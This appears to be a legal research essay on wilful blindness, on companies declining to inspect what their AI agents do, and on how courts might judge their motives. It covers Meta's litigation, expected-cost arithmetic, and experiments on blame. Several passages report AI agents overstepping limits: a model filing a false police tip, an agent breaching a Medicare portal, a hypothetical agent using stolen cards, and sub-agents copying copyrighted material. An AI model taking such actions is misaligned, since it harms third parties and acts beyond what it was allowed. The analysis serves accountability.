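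They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced federal litigation over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove the parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. Another described how lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The last concerned a presentation that researchers had planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

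Only the document about blocking research describes something close to a refusal to inspect. A company that removes a finding is hiding what it already knows. The presentation is harder to classify, because if lawyers keep a finding out of it, the researchers still know about it but the executives may not.

Williams found only probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct, and expressly declined to decide whether it had. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

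Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and disagreed with Williams. Yuan (2026) reports in *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* that a federal judge found Meta had not tried to destroy evidence. The judge let Meta keep certain communications confidential if it produced complete versions of the edited documents. A state court in Los Angeles held that lawyers may advise confidentially on the direction of future research, as long as nobody destroys evidence about the research or conceals it in litigation. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, cite both decisions in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, and argue that Williams's reasoning would strip the privilege from routine advice on reducing legal risk.

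The District's appeal court refused in July 2026 to overturn her orders, but it could have done so only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). A month earlier, a federal magistrate judge in California again declined to apply the crime-fraud exception but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

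The comparison with an AI developer is loose, because it is much harder to determine whether a social network harms teenagers' mental health than whether an agent used a stolen card. The dispute was also over privilege in a civil case, so nobody had to prove wilful blindness. The Los Angeles court's distinction still matters to AI developers, because a company that destroys a finding risks severe penalties and can avoid that risk by never running the study.

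### What happened to developers that looked

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police criticised the company for taking two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the middle of the same month. One of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable".

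Part of this criticism was about delay, which the companies could have avoided by looking and reporting sooner. But a developer that never looked might have escaped criticism altogether, because the police site had marked the false tip as spam and perhaps nobody would have traced it to a model.

Plaintiffs can also cite a company's disclosures against it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general brought against the company in October 2026. The main claims are that OpenAI gave unfounded assurances of safety and collected children's data without proper consent. The complaints also raise the danger of rogue agents, citing OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The states would probably have sued anyway, since their main claims don't depend on the admissions,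 but a rival that had never investigated its agents would have given them less to cite.

### Why not looking can pay

Suppose the invented company's agent has been passing on stolen data for a month, costing victims $3 million. If the company looks, it must report the thefts, repay the $3 million and pay a $2 million fine, for a total of $5 million. If it doesn't look, there is a 1 in 5 chance that somebody else discovers the thefts and the company pays the same $5 million. Its expected cost is then $1 million, so not looking saves it $4 million on average.

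Future thefts would only slowly offset the company's $4 million saving. Each further month adds $3 million to what the company may have to repay, but with a 1 in 5 chance of discovery, the expected cost is $600,000. It would take more than six further months of thefts to use up the saving.

An offence that requires knowledge makes ignorance even more attractive, because a company that doesn't know may escape the fine even if someone discovers the thefts. Treating blindness as knowledge removes that extra advantage. The other $4 million advantage remains, because in the example the company already pays the same amount whether it looked or not. Reporting would be cheaper only if a company that hadn't looked had to pay more than $25 million on discovery. A legislature could defend such a penalty as a deterrent. The penalty could also be consistent with equal blame, as long as companies that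 knew and kept quiet faced the same amount.

Sarch also points out that the existing doctrine covers conscious efforts to stay ignorant but gives courts too little to use against professionals who recklessly let their ignorance continue. A company that fears legal notice could leave its monitoring team so short of staff that no engineer proposes an inspection, and managers would then have no proposal to reject. His additional rule for reckless ignorance would cover some of these companies, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that the managers were aware of the risk.

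A duty to monitor models, such as the EU's, raises the chance of catching a company that avoids looking, because an inspector does not need to find the thefts to see that the company keeps no logs. But the company still decides how well it monitors, and managers who fear what they might find can use a classifier they know is poor.

Regulators can also reduce the legal risk of looking by protecting companies that disclose what they find. In a 2000 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered to waive the punitive part of a fine for companies that found a violation through their own audits, disclosed it within 21 days and corrected it. The agency could still recover whatever the company had gained from the violation. The 21 days began when anyone at the company had reasonable grounds to believe that a violation might have occurred, which takes less evidence than New York's test. The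 offer excluded violations that the government or a plaintiff would have identified anyway, so companies could not wait to be caught and still qualify.

In the example, waiving the $2 million fine reduces the cost of looking to $3 million, which is still three times the expected cost of not looking. The only way to reduce it further would be to excuse the company from repaying its victims, which would be unfair to them. It would work better to waive the fine for companies that report and also use inspections to raise the chance of discovery to 1 in 2. Refusing would then be more expensive than reporting if companies that refuse faced a total bill of just over $6 million if caught.

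California and New York offer little of this protection. Both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily. But neither law's reporting provisions bar the state from using a report against the developer that files it. In New York, officials must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who enforces the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A company with revenue above $500 million probably worries less about the fine for failing to report than about what others might do with the report.

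### Avoiding a duty, avoiding evidence and avoiding a crime

A lawyer may advise against a check to avoid a reporting duty, to avoid creating evidence for lawsuits, or because the check itself would be a crime. These motives sound similar but deserve different treatment.

Managers who refuse to inspect a model in order to avoid a reporting duty keep a regulator from learning something that the legislature decided it should know. They may reasonably worry, for example, that an early report would reveal a weakness before engineers had repaired it. But that is a reason to report in confidence, and hardly a reason to avoid learning about the weakness.

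The wish to avoid evidence is easier to defend. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice point out that opponents can exploit careless wording, such as a document that presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. A company that studies its own product also gives its opponents material that a less careful rival would not. These are good reasons to write precisely and to be clear about what is opinion, but they don't justify refusing to investigate.

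The company could also have its lawyers run the investigation. In the US, attorney-client privilege would then usually protect what employees told the lawyers, though not the underlying facts. The managers could find out whether the agent was passing on stolen data without giving opponents a record of every conversation about it.

Companies can abuse this protection too. In November 2026, lawyers for families and school districts asked a federal judge to sanction Meta for improperly claiming privilege. *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions* (Lozano, 2026) reports their claim that Meta had reversed its decision to withhold or redact about 93 percent of the documents examined so far in a court-ordered review. Meta says its lawyers acted in good faith. The judge is due to hear arguments on 14 December.

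Developers of image models have a much better legal reason to refuse one test. The most direct way to find out whether a model can produce sexual images of children is to ask it for them. If the model produces them, the tester has made material that is illegal to create or possess in many countries, and intending to improve safety may not be a defence. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests because existing law impeded them.

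Managers who refuse because the test itself would be unlawful would presumably welcome the answer from an authorised tester, whereas managers who fear a reporting duty or a lawsuit would not want it from anyone. But the excuse covers only the unlawful test. The developer can still search its training data for known illegal images and check whether a filter blocks the request before the model produces anything. If it does neither, it may lack the reasonable safeguards that the new EU bans require. The invented company can't use this excuse, because its engineers can lawfully test a shopping agent with fake card numbers.

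### The verdicts on managers who fear the answer

Suppose the company's managers reject the comparison with bank refunds only because they fear the duties and evidence that a positive result would create. Under the unrestricted equal-culpability thesis, they are as blameworthy as managers who know about the thefts, but no worse than managers who refuse the same check to protect privacy or save money.

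On Sarch's restricted thesis, the managers have committed a serious breach of the duty to inquire, because the law recognises almost no reason against running such a cheap and harmless comparison. The US Constitution protects people from compelled self-incrimination, so the managers might claim a legally recognised interest in not supplying evidence against themselves. But companies don't have that protection, and it doesn't entitle anyone to continue conduct that may be harming others. The managers could therefore be as culpable as if they knew. Their motive doesn't make the breach worse, though. Managers who skipped the same comparison to save a few dollars would be about as culpable.

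Yaffe's model also treats these managers like those who know, but with an odd side effect. Suppose that each day the payment tool earns the company $10,000 while the thefts cost other people $100,000. Managers who know about the thefts and carry on show that *s*, the weight they give to others' losses, is below 0.10. So do managers who refuse a free check. Now suppose that stopping the thefts also means reporting them and paying a $40,000 penalty. Stopping would then cost the company $50,000, so the upper limit on *s* rises to 0.50 for both groups. The threat of a penalty therefore appears to make both groups less culpable. Yaffe could reasonably exclude the penalty, on the ground that the law should give no weight to a wrongdoer's interest in escaping punishment. The limit would then return to 0.10.

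On Luban's and Michaels's tests, fear of a reporting duty can count in the managers' favour. Managers who would report a confirmed theft and switch off the payment tool have a strong reason not to confirm one. Those who would hide it lose less by looking, although they risk a heavier penalty if someone catches them later. Some managers may therefore refuse to look because they would obey the law if they knew, and under these tests they are less culpable than managers who know. They resemble Jeff, who stayed ignorant so that his conscience would not stop him, and it seems just as strange to blame them less. Managers who would have kept the agent running whatever they found are Luban's foxes, and the tests do not reduce their blame.

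For Husak and Callender, refusing in order to avoid legal notice is clearly worse. Unlike managers moved only by privacy or cost, managers who refuse for this reason want to avoid blame or liability, so they are wilfully ignorant. Charlow's narrower definition would cover them only if they feared criminal liability. It would exclude managers who worried only about civil lawsuits or a regulator's questions, although they might be just as indifferent to the victims. Neither definition should cover the image-model developer who refuses an unlawful test. That developer also wants to avoid liability, but for running the test, and would be content to learn the answer lawfully.

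Hellman's example of the defence lawyer shows that avoiding legal notice is sometimes acceptable, but her client's right to a defence and his need to trust her are what justify it. Nobody's rights depend in the same way on the company not knowing what its own agent does, so Hellman would find the managers' refusal unjustified.

Wieland would compare the managers with others who know about the thefts and hide them for fear of liability. Their motives are closely matched, so they are about equally blameworthy. He would also ask whether the managers would have looked if doing the right thing had been easier. Managers who would have accepted an offer like the Environmental Protection Agency's have a less bad motive than those who would have refused even then.

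Husak and Callender's proposed lesser-offence statute fits these managers almost perfectly, but would still punish them less than managers who know. Critics of that proposal have such calculating avoiders in mind. Under a statute without a motive requirement, they would be guilty of the same offence as managers who refused the comparison to save money, though a judge could consider the difference in motive at sentencing. Robbins would charge them with recklessness, and fear of a lawsuit would not justify the risk they imposed on cardholders.

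Sarch objects that a person who wants a defence may also have good grounds for not looking, and this could be true of some developers. Suppose a therapy service suspects that its chatbot has been helping one patient forge prescriptions. A manager could confirm this in a minute by opening the patient's record. But the service has promised patients that nobody will read their records, and cutting this patient off suddenly could be dangerous. The manager leaves the record closed and the chatbot running, mainly because she doesn't want a plaintiff's lawyer to prove that she knew.

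She appears to meet all four of Husak and Callender's conditions, but a colleague who cared only about the patient might have made the same decision. On Sarch's account, the patient's interests could make her failure to check a minor breach, or no breach at all, even though she was mainly protecting herself. Husak and Callender could reply that breaking a promise to a patient is not an "ordinary" means of finding out. That reply would clear her, but it depends on a good reason to leave the record closed, so her motive would no longer decide the case.

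## How can a court find the real reason?

The manager of the therapy service could tell a court that she left the record closed for the patient's sake. Unless she had told someone she feared a lawsuit, it would be hard to contradict her. Companies have a further advantage, because they usually have several reasons and can choose which to announce. If the invented company's managers say they were protecting privacy when they rejected the engineer's proposal, a court that cares about their actual reason needs evidence of whether privacy was that reason or a pretext.

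### Comparing the reason with what the company does

American courts already look for pretexts when lawyers select juries. Prosecutors may not reject jurors because of their race, so a prosecutor accused of doing so has to give another reason. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court compared the Black jurors Texas prosecutors had rejected with the white jurors they had kept. If a stated reason applied equally well to a white juror who stayed, that was evidence against it being the real reason.

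A court could also ask whether the company reads its users' sessions for other purposes. Suppose its billing staff open 300 sessions a day to settle disputes, and its advertising staff read others to learn what customers want. Privacy evidently does not stop the company from reading sessions when it stands to gain. But the court has to check whether these uses raise the same privacy concerns as the inspection the company refused. A customer who disputes a bill may have agreed to let staff read that session, and a program that uses sessions to train a model may never show them to a person. Even a clear inconsistency would show only that privacy was not the real reason, and the court would still have to find out whether the managers had another one, such as saving money.

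If managers cite cost, a court can compare the cost of inspection with their other spending. A company that pays $5,000 a day to catch customers who cheat on their bills can hardly say it could not afford $915 to find out whether its own agent was stealing.

The most useful evidence is usually a cheap and harmless check that the managers were offered and refused. Refusing the comparison with bank refunds counts against both excuses, but it doesn't prove that the managers feared the answer. They may have sincerely but wrongly believed that the comparison would break their promise to users. Their reply to the engineer may help settle this. Managers who ask whether there is a cheaper check, or one that leaves messages unread, seem to want the answer. If nobody offered a gentler check, the court learns much less.

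### Timing and the person who decided

If the company gave its reason before anyone suspected the agent, it did not invent the reason to deal with the suspicion. A reason first given afterwards is weaker evidence of sincerity, though it may still be genuine, because the managers may have had no earlier occasion to mention it. A change of reason is more suspicious. Suppose the managers tell the engineer in March that the check is too expensive, learn in April that it costs $915, and tell a journalist in May that they were protecting privacy. A court could infer that they had already decided to refuse and were looking for a justification, although people often have two reasons and mention only one at a time.

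It may also matter whether engineers or lawyers made the decision. Engineers are more likely to have thought about computing costs, and lawyers about liability, though lawyers also advise on privacy law and engineers can worry about being sued. The company's normal practice would help a court interpret the lawyers' involvement. If they review every monitoring proposal, their review of this one is weak evidence of the motive. Fear of liability becomes a more likely explanation if this was the only proposal managers had ever sent them, and they sent it a day after the first complaints.

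Attorney-client privilege may keep the best evidence from a court, as the dispute over Meta's research showed. A company could exploit this by having its lawyers make every sensitive decision. But it usually can't use the privilege selectively. If the managers say in their defense that their lawyers told them privacy law forbade the check, they will normally have to disclose the rest of the advice on that subject, including anything about lawsuits.

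Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case. Suppose a juror starts out thinking it equally likely that privacy was the real reason or a pretext. If insincere managers would refuse the refund comparison three times as often as sincere ones, the refusal raises the odds of a pretext to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If insincere managers are also four times as likely to let advertising staff read sessions, evidence that they did so raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. A juror who wanted to be 95 percent sure before convicting would still have to acquit. Multiplying the odds also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, and they may not be, because a badly run company might do both things out of carelessness. Nobody has measured how often sincere managers do either.

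### When there is more than one reason

Managers who fear a lawsuit may also dislike spending money and care about their users. If the law makes fear of liability an element of wilful blindness, it must also specify whether that fear has to be the only reason, a reason without which they would have run the check, or one reason among others.

| The managers' position | Fear is the only reason | Fear is decisive | Fear is present |
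|---|---|---|---|
| They refused only because they feared liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost alone would not have stopped them, but cost and fear together did | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fear alone or cost alone would have been enough | No | No | Yes |
| Cost alone was enough, and fear played a minor part | No | No | Yes |

The third row is a problem for the decisive-reason test. These managers would have refused out of fear even if the check had been free, yet they pass the test because they also didn't want to spend the money. The only-reason test would acquit nearly every company, since some ordinary business reason almost always exists. Lawyers generally mention lawsuits in meetings, and if the fear only has to be present, that alone could get a company in trouble.

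The instruction in *Jewell* required the defendant's ignorance to result "solely and entirely" from a purpose to avoid the truth. Those words leave open why he wanted to avoid it, so the instruction does not choose the only-reason test, although it appears to. If Patty left her son's crate shut so that she wouldn't know what was in it, her ignorance resulted entirely from that purpose, even though she wanted to keep the peace and had no thought of a trial.

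The instruction would matter more to managers who refused partly to save $915. Their ignorance was partly a side effect of saving money, so it did not result "solely" from a purpose to avoid the truth, and a jury that read the instruction literally would acquit them. It is more sensible to read this wording as protecting people whose ignorance has a separate cause, such as a courier with no key. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction omits the wording.

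American employment law offers a compromise. Since 1991, an employee claiming race or sex discrimination has needed to prove only that race or sex was a motivating factor in the employer's decision. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway still loses, but does not have to pay damages. A legislature could let a jury convict managers who refused to inspect a model partly because they feared liability, and reduce the sentence if they would have refused anyway.

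### Whose reason counts?

Suppose an operations manager turns down the engineer's proposal after the engineer tells her the cost. The company's lawyer has warned in a separate email that a positive result would create liability, and the press office later tells reporters that the company was protecting privacy. The operations manager's reason is the obvious one to examine because she made the decision, and the lawyer's warning matters if it influenced her. The press office had no part in the decision, so its statement is weak evidence of the real reason.

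The lawyer's fear of liability could have influenced the operations manager without her knowing. If the lawyer persuaded the finance department to cut the monitoring budget, the manager could truthfully say that there was no money. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable for discrimination when a hostile supervisor causes a dismissal by influencing the official who makes the final decision. By analogy, a court could trace the lack of money back to the lawyer's fear.

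The real reason is harder to find when a committee makes the decision. Suppose five managers all vote against the check, two because of cost, two because they fear liability and one because of privacy. Fear of liability decided two managers' votes, but it did not decide the outcome, because the committee would still have rejected the check by three votes to two if those managers had voted for it.

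A company's guilt usually depends on a crime by one of its employees, so prosecutors look for one person with the required state of mind. But *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes companies that divide duties so that no single employee has the guilty knowledge. It reports that most federal circuits have responded by adopting the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds together what different employees know.

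Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the doctrine much less weight. In its example, one employee files a certification, and another knows facts that make it false. Under collective knowledge, the company would be treated as knowing both that it had filed the certification and the facts that made it false. Under "collective intent", a court would also infer from this that the company had a guilty mind, although neither employee did. Covington finds that courts have been sceptical of both ideas in cases where applying them would have directly affected liability. The two accounts are compatible, because a court can endorse a doctrine in a case that it would have decided the same way without it.

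Even a court that accepts collective knowledge would have difficulty combining reasons. If one employee knows that the agent made a payment and another knows that the card was stolen, their combined knowledge describes a theft. But an engineer's concern about cost and a lawyer's fear of a lawsuit remain two separate reasons, and only some of the people involved acted on each.

Sarch's account avoids much of this difficulty because it leaves motive out of criminal culpability. *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant* (Ferzan, 2020), a review of his book, explains that he tries to extend wilful blindness to corporations, and the book has a chapter called "Corporations keeping themselves in the dark". A court applying his account to the invented company could ask how serious the breach of the duty to inquire was, without having to choose between the engineer's reason and the lawyer's. It would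 still need a way to attribute that breach to the company, for example by showing that senior managers had arranged for complaints never to reach the people who could act on them.

In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) also judges what a company knows by how it handles information. His test depends on how much effort managing the information would take and how similar companies would perform with the same information. The refund comparison takes little effort. If most companies with shopping agents made this comparison, that would be a strong reason to treat the invented company as knowing about the thefts, whatever its managers were thinking.

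### Evidence from the AI system itself

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to assess the people and firms behind an AI system by examining the system. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material though nobody told them to. The request is too general to show that the user knew about the copying or was wilfully blind to it.

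Mukherjee and Chang would have a court treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then graph how the developer, the deployer, the user and the agents affected one another, and use the graph to divide the blame.

For the invented company, the third feature would matter most. Engineers could testify that the agent had a detailed safeguard against overspending a customer's budget but none against using someone else's card. That would be good evidence that the company took less care of strangers than of customers. But the same design could result from a tight budget, an oversight or a lawyer's advice, so a court would still need emails and witnesses to establish a motive. Mukherjee and Chang's case studies also concern accidents, discrimination,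 policing and price-fixing, where liability often does not depend on why someone stayed ignorant.

### How ordinary people blame avoiders

If motive is an element of the offence, jurors usually have to decide what it was. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, review experiments on how people judge someone who avoids information. They write that people may infer that the avoider already suspected the truth, would have gone ahead anyway, or cares little about others. They conclude that people generally blame avoiders more than people who are ignorant by accident, but less than people who know.

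In *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (2023), Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues tested this with stories about chief executives. In one story, Taylor is deciding whether to sell a profitable fertiliser that may harm wildlife. A report mentions a new study of the risk without giving its findings, and Taylor decides not to look at the study. The company sells the fertiliser and it kills animals. In other versions, Taylor knows the findings or has never heard of the study.

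In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online rated the executive's responsibility from 0 to 10. Average ratings, calculated from the researchers' statistical model, were about 6.2 for accidental ignorance, 7.9 for wilful ignorance and 9.4 for knowledge. The rating for wilful ignorance was therefore slightly more than halfway between the other two. Participants also thought that the executive who avoided the study had stronger suspicions than the one who was accidentally ignorant.

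In the second experiment, the researchers told 395 people how likely the ignorant executive thought the harm was. The gap between wilful and accidental ignorance shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.9, so part of the extra blame in the first experiment probably came from guesses about what the wilfully ignorant executive suspected. Whether the executive put the chance at 20 or 50 percent made no clear difference. In the third experiment, 194 people learned what the executive would have done if they had known the truth. Executives who would have sold the product anyway received ratings about 1.2 points higher on average, which fits Luban's and Michaels's tests. But people still judged wilful ignorance somewhat more harshly than accidental ignorance.

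Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024), in *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, used more everyday stories. Rose, late for the dentist, parks without reading a sign that reserves the space for disabled drivers, and a man misses his therapy session. They ran four studies:

| What the researchers varied | People recruited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Rose knew, could have checked, or had no chance to know | 151 | Less responsibility if she had no chance to know; no significant difference between avoiding and knowing |
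| Whether she wanted to know | 452 | More responsibility if she did not want to know |
| Whether checking was easy or meant a long wait | 308 | Less responsibility if checking was hard |
| Whether the space was probably reserved | 303 | No significant difference |

Kovacevic and colleagues say that people judged avoiders to be as responsible as knowers. But the first study only failed to find a difference, with about 140 ratings in each group, which doesn't show that none exists. They suggest that other researchers may have found a difference by asking about culpability rather than responsibility. But Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues also asked about responsibility, and their participants rated knowing executives as more responsible.

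The studies of effort and of wanting to know are more useful for AI developers. They suggest that jurors would partly excuse managers if finding out would have taken a lot of effort, and would think better of managers who tried to find out but could not. The results on probability are less reassuring for defendants, because courts require awareness of a high probability, but participants seemed to care little whether the suspicion was strong or weak.

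Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023), in *Why blame the ostrich?*, ran two experiments based on *Jewell*. The defendant in their version carried a suitcase and deliberately avoided inspecting it. Participants thought his wilful ignorance partly met the requirement of a guilty mind, but less fully than knowledge. They held it against him as long as he suspected a crime, even if his suspicion was unreasonable or false, whereas Husak and Callender would require good grounds for the suspicion. Participants also saw him as more antisocial than someone who suspected nothing. According to the 2025 review, they expected him to steal when he had a chance to divide money with someone else.

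People also act on these judgments when money is at stake. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) ran a laboratory game in which one player chose an outcome for two people and could decline to learn what the other would receive. A third player could then punish the first. When the result was unfair, the third players gave lighter punishments to those who had declined to look than to those who had looked and chosen the same result. But according to the 2025 review, people sometimes also punish avoidance as a wrong in itself, which gives the lesser-offence view some support.

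### Could jurors grade the reasons?

These experiments suggest that jurors would think about motive whether or not a judge asked them to, but they don't show that jurors would identify it correctly. None of the experiments compared privacy, cost and fear of liability as reasons for not looking, and both the 2023 paper and the 2025 review propose research on different motives. None involved an AI developer or a company whose employees had different reasons. The stories about chief executives come closest, but each involves one person making one decision.

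Motives are hard to identify even in a simple experiment. In *Combatting Willful Ignorance*, Vu describes a review of 22 research projects with more than 6,000 participants. About 40 percent of the participants chose not to learn how their decisions would affect others. Some wanted an excuse to be selfish, but others may have been distracted or confused, and researchers have to find ways to tell these groups apart. A jury has to make the same distinction among managers who had months to prepare an explanation.

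Jurors may also lean towards the worst explanation. Simons cites a study in which people surprisingly often thought a defendant had acted with purpose when legal experts would have found recklessness at most. In another study, people tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment even where the law usually requires knowledge. A jury that thinks this way could convict the sincere managers along with the insincere ones.

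A judge could reduce the risk by asking jurors concrete questions. Did the managers know about the refund comparison when they refused? Did they understand that nobody would read any messages? Had they paid for similar checks before? Jurors can answer these questions from documents and testimony, and the answers would help them decide why the managers refused.

### The case for ignoring motive

Motive is hard to prove, which is a strong argument for leaving it out of the legal test. Simons explains that one practical justification for the wilful blindness doctrine is the difficulty of proving knowledge, particularly against white-collar defendants who have arranged to be able to deny it. If prosecutors also had to prove why these defendants avoided the truth, the defendants would have another way to avoid conviction. For example, they could record a concern for users' privacy in meeting minutes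 and discuss lawsuits only in person.

Hill and Shapira (2026) argue that public enforcers find it hard to assess a company's culture, so rules meant to improve it too often produce "cosmetic" compliance programmes. A rule about motive could just as easily lead companies to give cosmetic reasons for not inspecting their models. It would also favour large companies with good lawyers over a small developer whose engineer writes, carelessly but honestly, that everyone would rather not know what the model does.

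The argument is weaker than it seems, because criminal courts infer states of mind from conduct all the time. Prosecutors have to prove what a burglar intended to do inside a building, and to prove wilful blindness they have to show that the defendant was suspicious. Judges also consider motive when they sentence offenders, so it can't be impossible to assess. In American federal courts, a judge at sentencing generally needs to find a disputed fact only more likely than not, whereas a jury has to find the elements of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. On the invented figures, a 92 percent chance of a pretext would easily meet the judge's standard, though it might not meet the jury's.

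This makes sentencing a good place to consider weak evidence of motive. Managers who probably refused out of fear could receive a heavier sentence than those who probably meant to protect users, and an error would do less harm than a wrongful conviction or acquittal. But sentencing comes too late for managers whose reason was good enough to make them not guilty. For them, a court could use a test like Hellman's, which depends on what the available checks would have cost and exposed, so neither side would have to prove what the managers privately wanted. The prosecution would have to prove that the managers suspected the thefts and refused to look. The company would have to produce evidence of a good reason for refusing, much as Posner expected Deep to produce evidence that Aimster's encryption was valuable.
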